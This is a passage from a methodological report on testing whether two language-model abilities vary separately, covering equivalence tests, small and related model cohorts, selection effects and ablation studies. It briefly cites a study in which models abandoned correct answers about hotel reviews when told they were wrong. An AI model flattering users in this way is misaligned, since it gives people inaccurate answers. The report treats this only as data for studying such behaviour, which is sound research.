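Removing the effects of model size and release date does not force what remains of the scores to be negatively correlated, because neither is calculated from the scores. But removing them still leaves much of general capability in the scores. Ilić and Gignac found that size correlated with their general factor at only 0.54, or 0.62 by rank. Models of the same size can differ in their training, and companies release large and small models on the same day.

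Controlling for release date suits a claim about the models someone could choose between today. If attack and defence skills correlate only because both have improved over the years, they may be nearly unrelated among models released in the same month. Comparing models released within a short period tests this more directly than fitting a trend, if there are enough models. But controlling for date removes real progress in both skills, so the remaining correlation does not describe how they have developed together.

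Model size is more useful for testing whether two abilities grow together within one family of models. It leaves out too many of the differences between families, and the sizes of many leading models are unknown.

An average of other benchmarks is the best measure of general capability for testing whether an ability goes beyond it. Those benchmarks should be varied, and none should test either of the abilities being compared. An average of maths, science and translation scores might work for comparing attack and defence in cybersecurity. Whether to include coding scores is less clear, because controlling for them might also remove part of the skill needed to attack and defend a system. Reporting the results with and without coding would show how much including it changes them.

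An evaluator who only wants to predict B from A may not need to remove general capability, and removing it makes the scores less reliable because it takes away real variation and leaves the noise. If a test has a reliability of 0.90 and general capability accounts for 80% of its variance, the remainder is 20% of the variance, and half of that is noise. Two such remainders would correlate at only 0.5 even if they measured the same specific ability, so any correction for noise has to use the reliability of the remainders, not of the original scores.

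## Equivalence tests for absent or negligible effects

Every claim of a dissociation includes a negative claim, such as that the damage that lowered A spared B, or that A and B are unrelated. Researchers often support the negative claim with a p-value above 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if there were no effect. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a moderate one.

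Goertzen and Cribbie (2010), in *Detecting a lack of association*, simulated samples of 50 from a population in which two variables correlate at 0.2. The usual test was non-significant in 71% of samples, and anyone who took that to mean "unrelated" would have been wrong each time. Smaller samples make this mistake more likely, so researchers who want to show that two variables are unrelated would benefit from collecting less data.

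### When one change is significant and the other is not

A significant drop in A and a nonsignificant drop in B do not show that A fell more than B. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a 2005 blog post by Andrew Gelman that preceded his 2006 paper with Hal Stern, shows why. Suppose one effect is 25 and another is 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman points out that even p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two identical experiments do not show a reliable difference.

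*Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 papers from leading journals. In 157 of them the researchers had to compare two effects, and in 79 of those they compared significance levels instead of testing the difference. In the review's invented example of a dissociation, researchers found that damage to one brain area significantly slowed rats in a maze and damage to two neighbouring areas did not, and they concluded that the first area had a specific role in spatial memory.

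The remedy is to test the difference between the two changes directly. But even a clear difference doesn't show that B was unaffected. If disabling part of a model lowers A by 30 points and B by 10, the difference may be highly significant even though B also fell, so the claim about B needs its own test.

### Two one-sided tests

Drug regulators have a similar problem when a manufacturer wants to show that a new formulation delivers as much of a drug as the old one. The common practice was to test for a difference and, if there was none, to check that the study had enough power. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, compared this with a procedure that reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the difference is too large to ignore until the data show otherwise. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, adapted the procedure for psychologists.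 For an altered AI model, it works like this:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin m, the smallest change in B that would matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out a fall of m or more, at the 5% level.
3. Test whether they rule out a rise of m or more, also at the 5% level.
4. Conclude that the change is smaller than m only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses one end of it and leaves 5% beyond that end. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true change can't be beyond both margins at once. If only a loss matters, the second step alone is enough.

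Suppose researchers set an equivalence margin of 3 points and then disable (ablate) part of a model. Its accuracy on B falls from 71.0% to 69.8% on the same 500 items. The model now gets six fewer items right, but the result of the equivalence test depends on how many answers changed in each direction. The table gives two invented possibilities.

| | Few answers changed | Many answers changed |
|---|---|---|
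| Right before, wrong after | 16 | 40 |
| Wrong before, right after | 10 | 34 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Standard error (points) | 1.02 | 1.72 |
| p-value for the usual test of no change | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 90% interval (points) | −2.9 to +0.5 | −4.0 to +1.6 |
| Equivalent within 3 points? | Yes | Not shown |

The standard error is √(c − d²) / √n, where c is the share of answers that changed, d is the change in accuracy and n is the number of items. In the first column, c is 26/500 = 0.052 and d is −0.012, so the standard error is 0.0102, or 1.02 points. The estimate is (−1.2 + 3) / 1.02 = 1.77 standard errors above the lower margin (p = 0.04) and 4.1 below the upper one (p < 0.001), so both tests succeed.

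In the second column, the data can't rule out a loss of 4 points. Yet the usual test gives a higher p-value there, so a researcher who took a non-significant result to mean that the capability was spared would be more confident of this in the second column, where the evidence for it is weaker.

The example passes only if fewer than about 30 answers changed. Real models often change more answers than that. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of answers that switched between right and wrong was 12%, which would have made the example fail. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

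When the true change is zero, 80% power requires about c × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m² items, where c is the share of answers that change and m is the margin. With 12% of answers changing and a margin of 3 points, that is about 1,140 items. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Singh's tables use 0.842 instead of 1.282. This gives about 60% power (calculated for this report) rather than the intended 80%, because an estimate can fail at either margin.

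### A retrained model with one task spared

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used equivalence tests on a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Yuan trained the model to prefer some answers about company filings over others, and measured how this affected its performance on three tasks with 160 items each. The tasks were to extract a company's stock symbol, a section and a date from a passage, to write a command for a software tool, and to sort queries into five categories. Yuan repeated the training eight times with different random seeds and set the equivalence margin at 5 points.

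| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval across training runs | 90% interval across items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 | −2.1 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.9 |
| Tool commands | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 |
| Sorting queries | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 | −35.7 to −24.7 | −34.9 to −25.5 |

Extraction passed the equivalence test and sorting clearly failed it. Tool commands got worse, since both intervals exclude zero, but the test did not settle whether the loss was smaller than 5 points. The interval across training runs fits within that margin, but the interval across items extends just beyond it because five items accounted for 28 of the 45 answers lost over the eight runs. A different set of items could therefore have produced a larger loss, and an analysis of the training runs alone would have missed this possibility.

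The result is good evidence that this training can damage sorting while leaving extraction almost intact. But it is a single dissociation, so extraction may have survived because it was the easier task. The training data also covered the same section of the same company's filings for at least half of the extraction items, and that familiarity may have protected performance on extraction.

Strict scoring would also have made a change of style look like a lost ability. Partway through training, extraction accuracy averaged 62% when an answer had to match the expected text exactly, but 99% when "1" counted as a match for "Item 1".

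### Choosing the margin

Yuan calls the 5-point margin, which amounts to 8 of the 160 items, a matter of judgement. Yuan fixed it before the main runs but after pilot runs with two of the eight seeds, so only the results from the other six seeds were unseen.

Some studies derive the margin from another quantity. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) tests whether cleaner text helps a system find the right passages. Cleaning raised text quality by 0.18 on a scale with a range of 4 points. The same proportional gain in retrieval accuracy would be 0.18 / 4 = 0.045, which the paper uses as its margin.

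To test for a dissociation, researchers can set the margin using what the rival explanation, that A and B are one ability, predicts. Suppose ordinary models that score 25 points lower on A also score about 8 points lower on B. If an ablation lowers A by 25 points, the rival explanation predicts that B will fall by about 8. Showing that B fell by less than 3 points would be strong evidence against that explanation. A margin of 10 points could not test it, because a drop of 8 would fall within the margin.

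Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin set it at the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This makes a study's limits visible, but it is a poor basis for claiming that an ability was spared, because smaller studies would class larger losses as negligible.

Choosing the margin after seeing the data undermines the test, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. In the second column of the ablation example, a researcher who saw the interval first could decide that 5 points was negligible and report equivalence. Even a small change in the margin can change the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of network designs by prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

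A partial safeguard is to report the smallest margin at which the test would have passed, so that readers can apply their own. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports this and also set a margin of 5 points in advance. One system built on GPT-5.3-chat matched GPT-5.2 within that margin, but matching Claude Opus 4.6 would have required a margin of 7 points, so the paper reports only near-parity there.

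Many claims of equivalence have no margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that compressing a model did it little or no harm, and none had a margin stated in advance.

### Correlations near zero and correlations below 0.9

Goertzen and Cribbie give a version of the procedure for correlations. The researcher chooses a limit r*, such as 0.3, below which a correlation would be negligible. With Fisher's transformation, z(r) = atanh(r), the two tests are

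(z(r) − z(r*)) × √(n − 3) ≤ −1.645 and (z(r) + z(r*)) × √(n − 3) ≥ 1.645

If both hold, the true correlation lies between −r* and r*. Showing this takes a lot of data. With a true correlation of zero and 100 cases, Goertzen and Cribbie found power above 80% only for the widest limit they tried, 0.3. Evaluators rarely have 100 independent models.

But two abilities don't have to be unrelated to be distinct. Height and weight are clearly different things, though taller people tend to be heavier. To show that two abilities vary separately, it is enough to show that their correlation is below some high cut-off, such as 0.9. This requires only the first of the two tests, with 0.9 in place of r*. (Rönkkö and Cho's rule about the upper limit of a 95% interval is the same kind of test, at a stricter 2.5% level.)

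Robinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between unaided performance and performance under misleading advice in 18 cases. By this report's calculations, these data could not have shown that the correlation was negligible, because with so few cases and a limit of 0.3 the test would fail even if the observed correlation were exactly zero. The same data easily show that the correlation is below 0.9, since the observed value is 4.6 standard errors below that cut-off and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.61.

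That success is less secure than it looks. Counting each of the six models as a single case raises the upper limit to 0.85. The cut-off also has to allow for noise. If each score had a reliability of 0.7, the cut-off for the scores should be 0.63 rather than 0.9, so the limit of 0.61 would only just pass and 0.85 would fail.

### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods can measure support for the absence of an effect directly, but they require a prior, a statement of how plausible different effects were before seeing the data. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. In the ablation example, one hypothesis might be that the true change in B is exactly zero, and the other that it follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. When 26 answers changed, the Bayes factor is 1.3 in favour of no change, which is almost no evidence either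 way. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it rises to 5.0 on the same data, because the wider prior gave much of its probability to large changes that did not occur.

When 74 answers changed, the wider prior still gives a Bayes factor of 4.7 in favour of no change, although the equivalence test could not rule out a loss of 4 points. The results can differ because this Bayes factor compares a change of exactly zero with a particular spread of possible changes, whereas the equivalence test checks whether the change was smaller than 3 points.

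Using a region of practical equivalence is closer to an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a range of negligible changes, again from −3 to +3 points, and calculates the probability that the true change lies inside it. A flat prior, which treats all changes as equally plausible, gives 96% when 26 answers changed and 85% when 74 did. The normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 points raises the second figure to 96%. But that prior put 87% of the probability inside the region before the model answered any questions, so most of the apparent support for sparing came from the prior.

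## How much a small group of models can show

Robinson and colleagues compared six models, Krakauer compared 19, and Contreras compared 25. Groups of this size are common in LLM research, and even with perfect tests, researchers can use them to answer only some questions about whether two abilities vary separately.

The table shows what a group of n models can establish if the models are independent and the scores contain no noise. It uses Fisher's transformation, with s = √(n − 3). The last three columns give the limits at which a study has 80% power.

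| Models (n) | 95% interval if the observed correlation is 0 | Weakest true correlation it can distinguish from 0 | Narrowest range it can confirm if the true correlation is 0 | Strongest true correlation it can show to be below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.88 | 0.96 | ±0.97 | −0.28 |
| 10 | ±0.63 | 0.79 | ±0.80 | 0.49 |
| 15 | ±0.51 | 0.67 | ±0.69 | 0.64 |
| 30 | ±0.36 | 0.49 | ±0.51 | 0.76 |
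| 50 | ±0.28 | 0.39 | ±0.40 | 0.80 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 0.28 | ±0.29 | 0.84 |
| Formula | tanh(1.96/s) | tanh(2.80/s) | tanh(2.93/s) | tanh(1.47 − 2.49/s) |

The constants come from a normal approximation, which is rough for five models. For example, 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. The value 1.47 is atanh(0.9).

The same formulas give the number of models a study needs. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes 3 + (2.80 / atanh 0.5)², or about 29 models. If two abilities are unrelated, a study needs about 32 models to show that their correlation is within 0.5 of zero, 93 to show that it is within 0.3, and 212 to show that it is within 0.2. Showing that a true correlation of 0.8 is below 0.9 takes about 48 models.

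Small groups of models are most useful when the true correlation is extreme. Ten models are nearly always enough to show that the correlation between two unrelated abilities is below 0.9. But unrelated abilities seem to be rare among LLMs. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, and it takes about 24 models to show that a true correlation of 0.73 is below 0.9.

Ten models can also confirm a very close relation. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) tested a measure that predicts how well image-recognition models will handle unfamiliar kinds of image. Across ten models, one per type of architecture, the measure's rank correlation with actual accuracy was 0.986, which gives a 95% interval from 0.94 to almost 1 (calculated for this report).

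### Six models and 79 models

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told them their answers were wrong. Jittham suspected that a model that already called most reviews genuine would seem to resist this pressure because it had little room to move further. Across the six models, the correlation between how often a model first called reviews genuine and how often it abandoned correct answers was −0.16 (p = 0.77), with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to +0.70.

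Jittham's appendix calls this result "inconclusive, not evidence against the ceiling effect" and calculates that detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models. This is sound reporting, since the result could have been presented as evidence that the two tendencies are separate. The result also depends heavily on one model. Without GPT-4.1, which initially called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, the correlation among the other five is +0.54 (calculated for this report). Jittham recommends 15 to 20 models for future work, but even 20 would give 80% power only for correlations above about 0.59.

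Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, gave 79 models the same 80 creative prompts. They scored each answer for imagination within the limits of the prompt and for hallucination, meaning content that the prompt did not support. Their simulations found 80% power for a correlation of 0.31, or 0.45 after allowing for 63 correlations at once. When people rated the answers, the correlation between imagination and hallucination was −0.14, much like Jittham's −0.16, but the interval ran only from −0.37 to +0.11. (Automatic scoring gave −0.41.)

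Noise was a bigger problem for this study than the number of models. Differences between prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variance in scores, and differences between models for 0.41%. Tang and colleagues estimate reliabilities of 0.567 for imagination and 0.765 for hallucination. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, scores for two perfectly correlated abilities would correlate at only √(0.567 × 0.765) = 0.66. Detecting a correlation of 0.31 between scores therefore means detecting one of about 0.47 between abilities (calculated for this report). Doubling the number of prompts would raise the reliability for imagination to about 0.72. Jittham, by contrast, needed more models.

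### More questions do not add models

A longer test gives a more precise score for each model, but it doesn't show how other models would have scored. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The margin of error on each score was less than one percentage point (calculated for this report). But with only nine models, a correlation of 0.60 between those scores and scores on an equally long test of something else would have a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.90.

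Longer tests reduce the number of models a study needs, but only up to a limit. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.8 and a researcher wants to show that the correlation is below 0.9. If each test has a reliability of 0.80, noise shrinks these correlations to 0.64 and 0.72, and telling them apart takes about 280 models. Raising the reliability to 0.95 takes nearly five times as many questions and cuts the number of models to 83. With unlimited questions, the study would still need 48 models.

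Some researchers enlarge their sample by counting each model's result on each task as a separate case. Robinson and colleagues, for example, counted 18 cases from six models. Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, and it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

Pooling can also distort the correlation itself. If one kind of puzzle is easier for every model, both with and without advice, the pooled scores will tend to correlate even if the two abilities are unrelated across models. Averaging each model's results over the tasks avoids both problems but leaves only six data points.

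Treating pairs of models as independent causes a similar problem, because two pairs can share a model. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) studies 20 variants from one family, which make 190 pairs. It computes its intervals by resampling the questions and recalculating all 190 correlations together. This accounts for the overlap between pairs, but it does not show how much the results would change with other variants.

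Pooling did less harm in another of Jittham's analyses, which compared each model with itself to test whether pressure made it call more reviews genuine. This analysis also treated 1,200 judgements per condition as independent. The paper reports an average increase of 12.8 points, although the increases it lists for the six models average 11.2. Based only on the variation among those six models, the interval is 7.1 to 15.2 points (calculated for this report). The effect still holds because the increase appeared in all six models.

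### Related models

Developers often retrain one base model in many ways, or shrink a large model into several small ones. They also train models on other models' outputs, which is called distillation, and most of them use much of the same internet text. Some cohorts count different settings of one model as separate models, as Tang and colleagues do with the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4 Fast.

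Models' names do not always show which ones are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of 21 models to find out which had developed from the same random starting point. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model, came from Llama 2. But the test treats two models as independent if they started separately, even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Either kind of overlap could still make their scores similar.

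The effect of relatedness depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the correlation between two members of the same family. In families of m models, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent models by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative.

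A correlation is the average, across models, of each model's standardised score on A times its standardised score on B. The formula therefore needs the ICC of these products. If A and B are unrelated, this is the ICC for A times the ICC for B.

Suppose a cohort has 30 models in six families of five, and family members correlate at 0.7 on each ability. The ICC of the products is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.49 = 2.96, and the 30 models give about as much information as ten independent ones. According to the table, this raises the weakest detectable correlation from 0.49 to 0.79. Testing more models from the same families would help little, because six such families can never give more information than 6 / 0.49, or about 12, independent models.

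Unequal family sizes make this worse. Tang and colleagues' 79 models came from 18 providers, but OpenAI supplied 18 of the models. With the same ICC of 0.49, a cohort with those family sizes would be equivalent to about 17 independent models (calculated for this report), though the real ICC may be lower.

Tang and colleagues checked for this by removing each provider in turn. With one of their three scoring methods, as few as 17% of the main correlations survived a removal, while at least 70% survived with the other two. Part of the loss may come from lower statistical power, since OpenAI accounts for almost a quarter of the models.

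### How many independent models there are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when the models came from the same company and by about 8 when they shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

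*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between related and unrelated models when 15 models estimated quantities. However, the 15 models included few related pairs, so this is a weak test.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so Kohli calculated the effective number of models as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, meaning that the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, a panel of models with the same average correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes, however many models it had.

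Kohli's figure does not imply that nine models count as two in a study of whether abilities vary separately, because it describes errors on individual questions, including some that all nine models share. A question that misleads every model lowers all their scores equally, so it has no effect on the correlation between two benchmarks. That correlation is affected by how much more alike the scores of related models are than those of other models in the cohort.

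Researchers can allow for relatedness without estimating an ICC by resampling whole families, as Desai and colleagues did. The method is to draw families at random with replacement, include every model from each one, and recalculate the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of results, which determines the interval. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) resampled groups of conversations between models in the same way. The intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as those calculated by treating the conversations as independent, which is equivalent to losing more than half the data.

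Resampling becomes unreliable when there are few families. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) resampled its 16 families of datasets but left out its six families of algorithms one at a time, because six were too few to resample. The study of conversations resampled only five groups, so even its wider intervals may be too narrow.

Biologists have the same problem when they compare related species. Joseph Felsenstein explained in 1985 that species are not independent cases, because they inherit traits from common ancestors. Suppose 20 closely related species all have large bodies and long lives, while 20 species from another group have small bodies and short lives. The two traits correlate strongly across the 40 species, but the difference between the groups may have arisen only once. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) notes that the effective number of species can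 be one in extreme cases.

Biologists now often include the evolutionary tree in their statistical models. In an example with plants, *Meta-analysis with the glmmTMB R package* (2026) attributes about 74% of the variation between species to shared ancestry. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers similar trees for LLMs from the text they generate. A tree describes LLMs more crudely than it describes most animals, because one LLM can learn from the outputs of several families.

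A simpler check is to calculate the correlation within each family as well as across all models, as *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) does. In the example of the 40 species, the correlation might disappear within each group.

### Studying only the best models

Evaluators often test only frontier models, the most capable ones available. Those models differ less from one another than models in general do, which usually lowers correlations.

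Suppose A and B correlate at r among all models, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Then B = rA + e, where e is the part of B that A does not predict and has a variance of 1 − r². If the selected models have a standard deviation of only u on A, and nothing else about the relation changes, the variance of B becomes r²u² + 1 − r². The correlation is then

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.4, this gives 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47.

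The lower correlation correctly describes the frontier models, but not models in general. It is lower because the frontier models vary less in A, not because A predicts B less accurately. In both groups, the best prediction of B from A has a typical error of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

Selecting models on a combined score can make the correlation between A and B negative. A model that is mediocre at A reaches the top tenth on A + B only if it is exceptionally good at B. The table shows the effect for normally distributed abilities with equal variances.

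| Correlation among all models | Correlation in the top tenth on A + B |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 |
| 0.8 | +0.21 |

Any true correlation below about 0.71 becomes negative in this selection, which a researcher could easily mistake for a trade-off between the two abilities. Selecting on an average of many benchmarks has a weaker effect, because A and B are only a small part of that average.

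*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) showed how much agreement between benchmarks depends on the choice of models. The paper analysed more than 40 benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across small random sets of models, tau had a standard deviation of nearly 0.25. Agreement between Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99.

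Perlitz and colleagues also compared groups of randomly chosen models with groups of models next to each other in the rankings. Agreement was lower for the neighbouring models, especially in small groups. They suggest this is because rankings are less stable among models with similar scores. That is probably part of the reason, but a narrower range of ability would lower agreement even without noise.

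They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range, and reporting agreement for both wide and narrow groups. Reporting both is especially important for claims that abilities are distinct, because almost any two abilities can look closely related in a group that runs from tiny models to the best available. Ten models is a low minimum for such claims, since the first table shows that ten can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.79 or more.

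*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) followed this advice with 15 models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol. It reports a standard error of about 0.27 for a correlation near zero and reasonably concludes that this is enough to tell strong agreement from little or none.

### Getting more evidence

Public leaderboards offer the largest cohorts. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) used public answers to individual questions on three benchmarks, with between 409 and 447 models per benchmark. But the models on such leaderboards are often closely related. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) counts 58 or 59 Qwen models in similar data, along with about 20 each from Google, Meta and IBM. Also, only 39 models in the 2025 study had at least 70 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to frontier models.

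Pooling has another weakness when different benchmarks cover different models. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, but it accepts pairs of benchmarks with as few as five shared models. For a single pair with five shared models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.98 (calculated for this report).

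A good test of whether a relation holds more widely is to predict the scores of a model family left out of the analysis. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) did this for models that convert text into lists of numbers. Using scores on five benchmarks, it predicted 87% of the variance in other scores for one left-out family but only 32% for another.

Checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different stages of training, are an easy source of extra scores. But they are not independent models, and most abilities improve during training, so a high correlation between two abilities across checkpoints is weak evidence that they are the same. Checkpoints are more useful for showing when abilities develop. If ability A stops improving halfway through training while ability B keeps improving, the two have changed separately in that model.

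Training many small models gives researchers more control. They could train 50 models from different random starting points, each on a randomly chosen mixture of code, fiction and textbooks, and test whether the mixture affects A and B differently. The models would still share sources of text, but their mixtures would be chosen independently. The main limitation is that small models may lack A or B, or may combine them differently from large models.

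Preregistration fixes the cohort, the benchmarks, the grouping into families and the cut-off correlation in advance. It doesn't add models, but researchers can also use it to calculate what the cohort could show. With eight independent models and noiseless scores, the observed correlation would have to be below about 0.63 to show that the true one is below 0.9. A researcher who expects a correlation of about 0.7 would learn before testing anything that eight models are too few, and could plan an experiment on a single model instead.

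## Damaging or retraining one model to separate two abilities

Researchers can test whether two abilities are distinct without a cohort of models. They alter one model, then compare the altered copy with the original on both abilities. They can repeat this with as many alterations and questions as their resources allow.

Researchers alter a model in three main ways. Ablation switches off chosen parts of the network, and they often call the damage a lesion. Steering leaves the network whole but adds a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it runs. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrow set of examples.

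Damaging or retraining one model is the natural way to test whether two abilities can change separately. It can also provide evidence that the abilities use separate mechanisms, if the researchers know which parts they altered and what those parts do. It does not show how the abilities vary across models, or how well one predicts the other. For example, retraining the invented model M6 separated arithmetic from translation, although the two were closely correlated across models.

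In 2001 the psychologist Saul Sternberg set out the standard behind such experiments, which he called separate modifiability. Two processes meet it if one intervention changes only the first and another changes only the second. Showing that an intervention spared an ability is the demanding part, because it requires an equivalence test. Sternberg also distinguished pure measures, which reflect only one of the processes, from composite measures, which reflect both.

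### From brains to language models

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) applies a distinction from neuroscience, between formal and functional linguistic competence, to LLMs. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as the rule that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" rather than "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding.

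In people, brain damage can impair either language or thought while largely sparing the other. Some patients with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. People with semantic dementia can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when the test uses pictures. Brain scans also support the distinction, since the regions that respond to sentences don't respond to arithmetic, logic or computer code.

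Mahowald and colleagues argued that LLMs had mastered formal competence in English but not functional competence. GPT-3, for example, could add two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones. Newer models no longer fail in these ways. Even at the time, the failures were weak evidence of two abilities, because a gap between average scores shows only that a model did better on one set of tasks than on another.

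The paper also speculated that models might need separate machinery for the two kinds of competence, as brains do, but conceded that a system without it could in theory behave the same way. Also, a patient can see a chess problem on a board, but a text-only LLM gets every problem in words, so damage to its language ability could easily ruin its reasoning too. The dissociation in brains is a good reason to look for one in LLMs, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

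In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for separate formal and functional mechanisms in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five formal tasks, such as choosing the right verb form after "the keys on the cabinet", and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital. For each task they searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when activity in the rest is replaced with activity from a different input.

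They first measured overlap, the share of connections in either of two circuits that belong to both. The median overlap was 15% between two formal tasks, 11% between two functional tasks, and 11% between a formal task and a functional one. Formal tasks therefore shared little more with one another than with functional tasks, which is evidence against a single language network.

They also ran each circuit on the other tasks. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance, the median was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two kinds. This favours a split, though a weak one, because a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance on a second task is far from a shared mechanism.

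### What a convincing lesion study needs

Suppose a model scores 80 on each of two abilities, A and B. Researchers find the units that matter most for each ability and remove growing shares of them. They also remove units at random.

| Share of all units removed | A's units removed | B's units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | A 68, B 79 | A 79, B 70 | A 79, B 79 |
| 1% | A 52, B 77 | A 77, B 55 | A 78, B 77 |
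| 2% | A 35, B 72 | A 73, B 38 | A 74, B 73 |

The random lesions show how much harm comes from damage of any kind. Removing 2% of the units from A's list lowers the score on B by 8 points, and a random lesion of the same size lowers it by 7. General damage therefore explains nearly all of the loss, so the 8-point drop is little evidence that B uses the units on A's list.

Removing random parts of a model sometimes does as much harm as removing targeted ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests that removed attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In Qwen3 models, removing heads that appeared to have a role in logic hurt accuracy far more than removing random ones. A Mistral model deteriorated sharply either way, so the test could not show that its chosen heads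 were special.

One random lesion may be unusually mild or severe, so it is better to try several. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes five random selections at every lesion size. The control units should also be about as active as the targeted ones. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) compares units that respond to reasoning about other minds with the least active units in 20 models. This is a weak control because switching off units that barely respond is unlikely to do much harm.

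The two lesions should do similar damage overall, because otherwise one copy may just be worse than the other. In the table, the targeted 1% lesions lowered the total score by 31 and 28 points. Testing several lesion sizes makes this matching easier and guards against relying on a crossover that appears at only one size. It also allows a state-trace plot, which shows each copy's score on one ability against its score on the other. If both lesions reduced one shared resource, all the altered copies would lie on a single rising curve, but here the two kinds of lesion form separate branches.

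Researchers should use one set of questions to choose which units to remove and another to test the effect of removing them. A search through thousands of units will find some whose removal has the desired effect on particular questions by chance. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds and other models shows whether the result depends on a chance choice of units or on one particular model.

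The way researchers switch off a unit also affects the result. Hanna and colleagues explain that setting its activity to zero can put the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training, so performance may collapse even if the unit was irrelevant to the task. Replacing the activity with its average, or with activity from another input, usually causes less of this unintended damage.

Finally, a study needs to find one change to the model that impairs the first ability more than the second, and another that does the reverse. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) found that removing single units disrupted the handling of parts of words more than the handling of whole words, so it reports only a single dissociation.

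### Lesions that imitate aphasia

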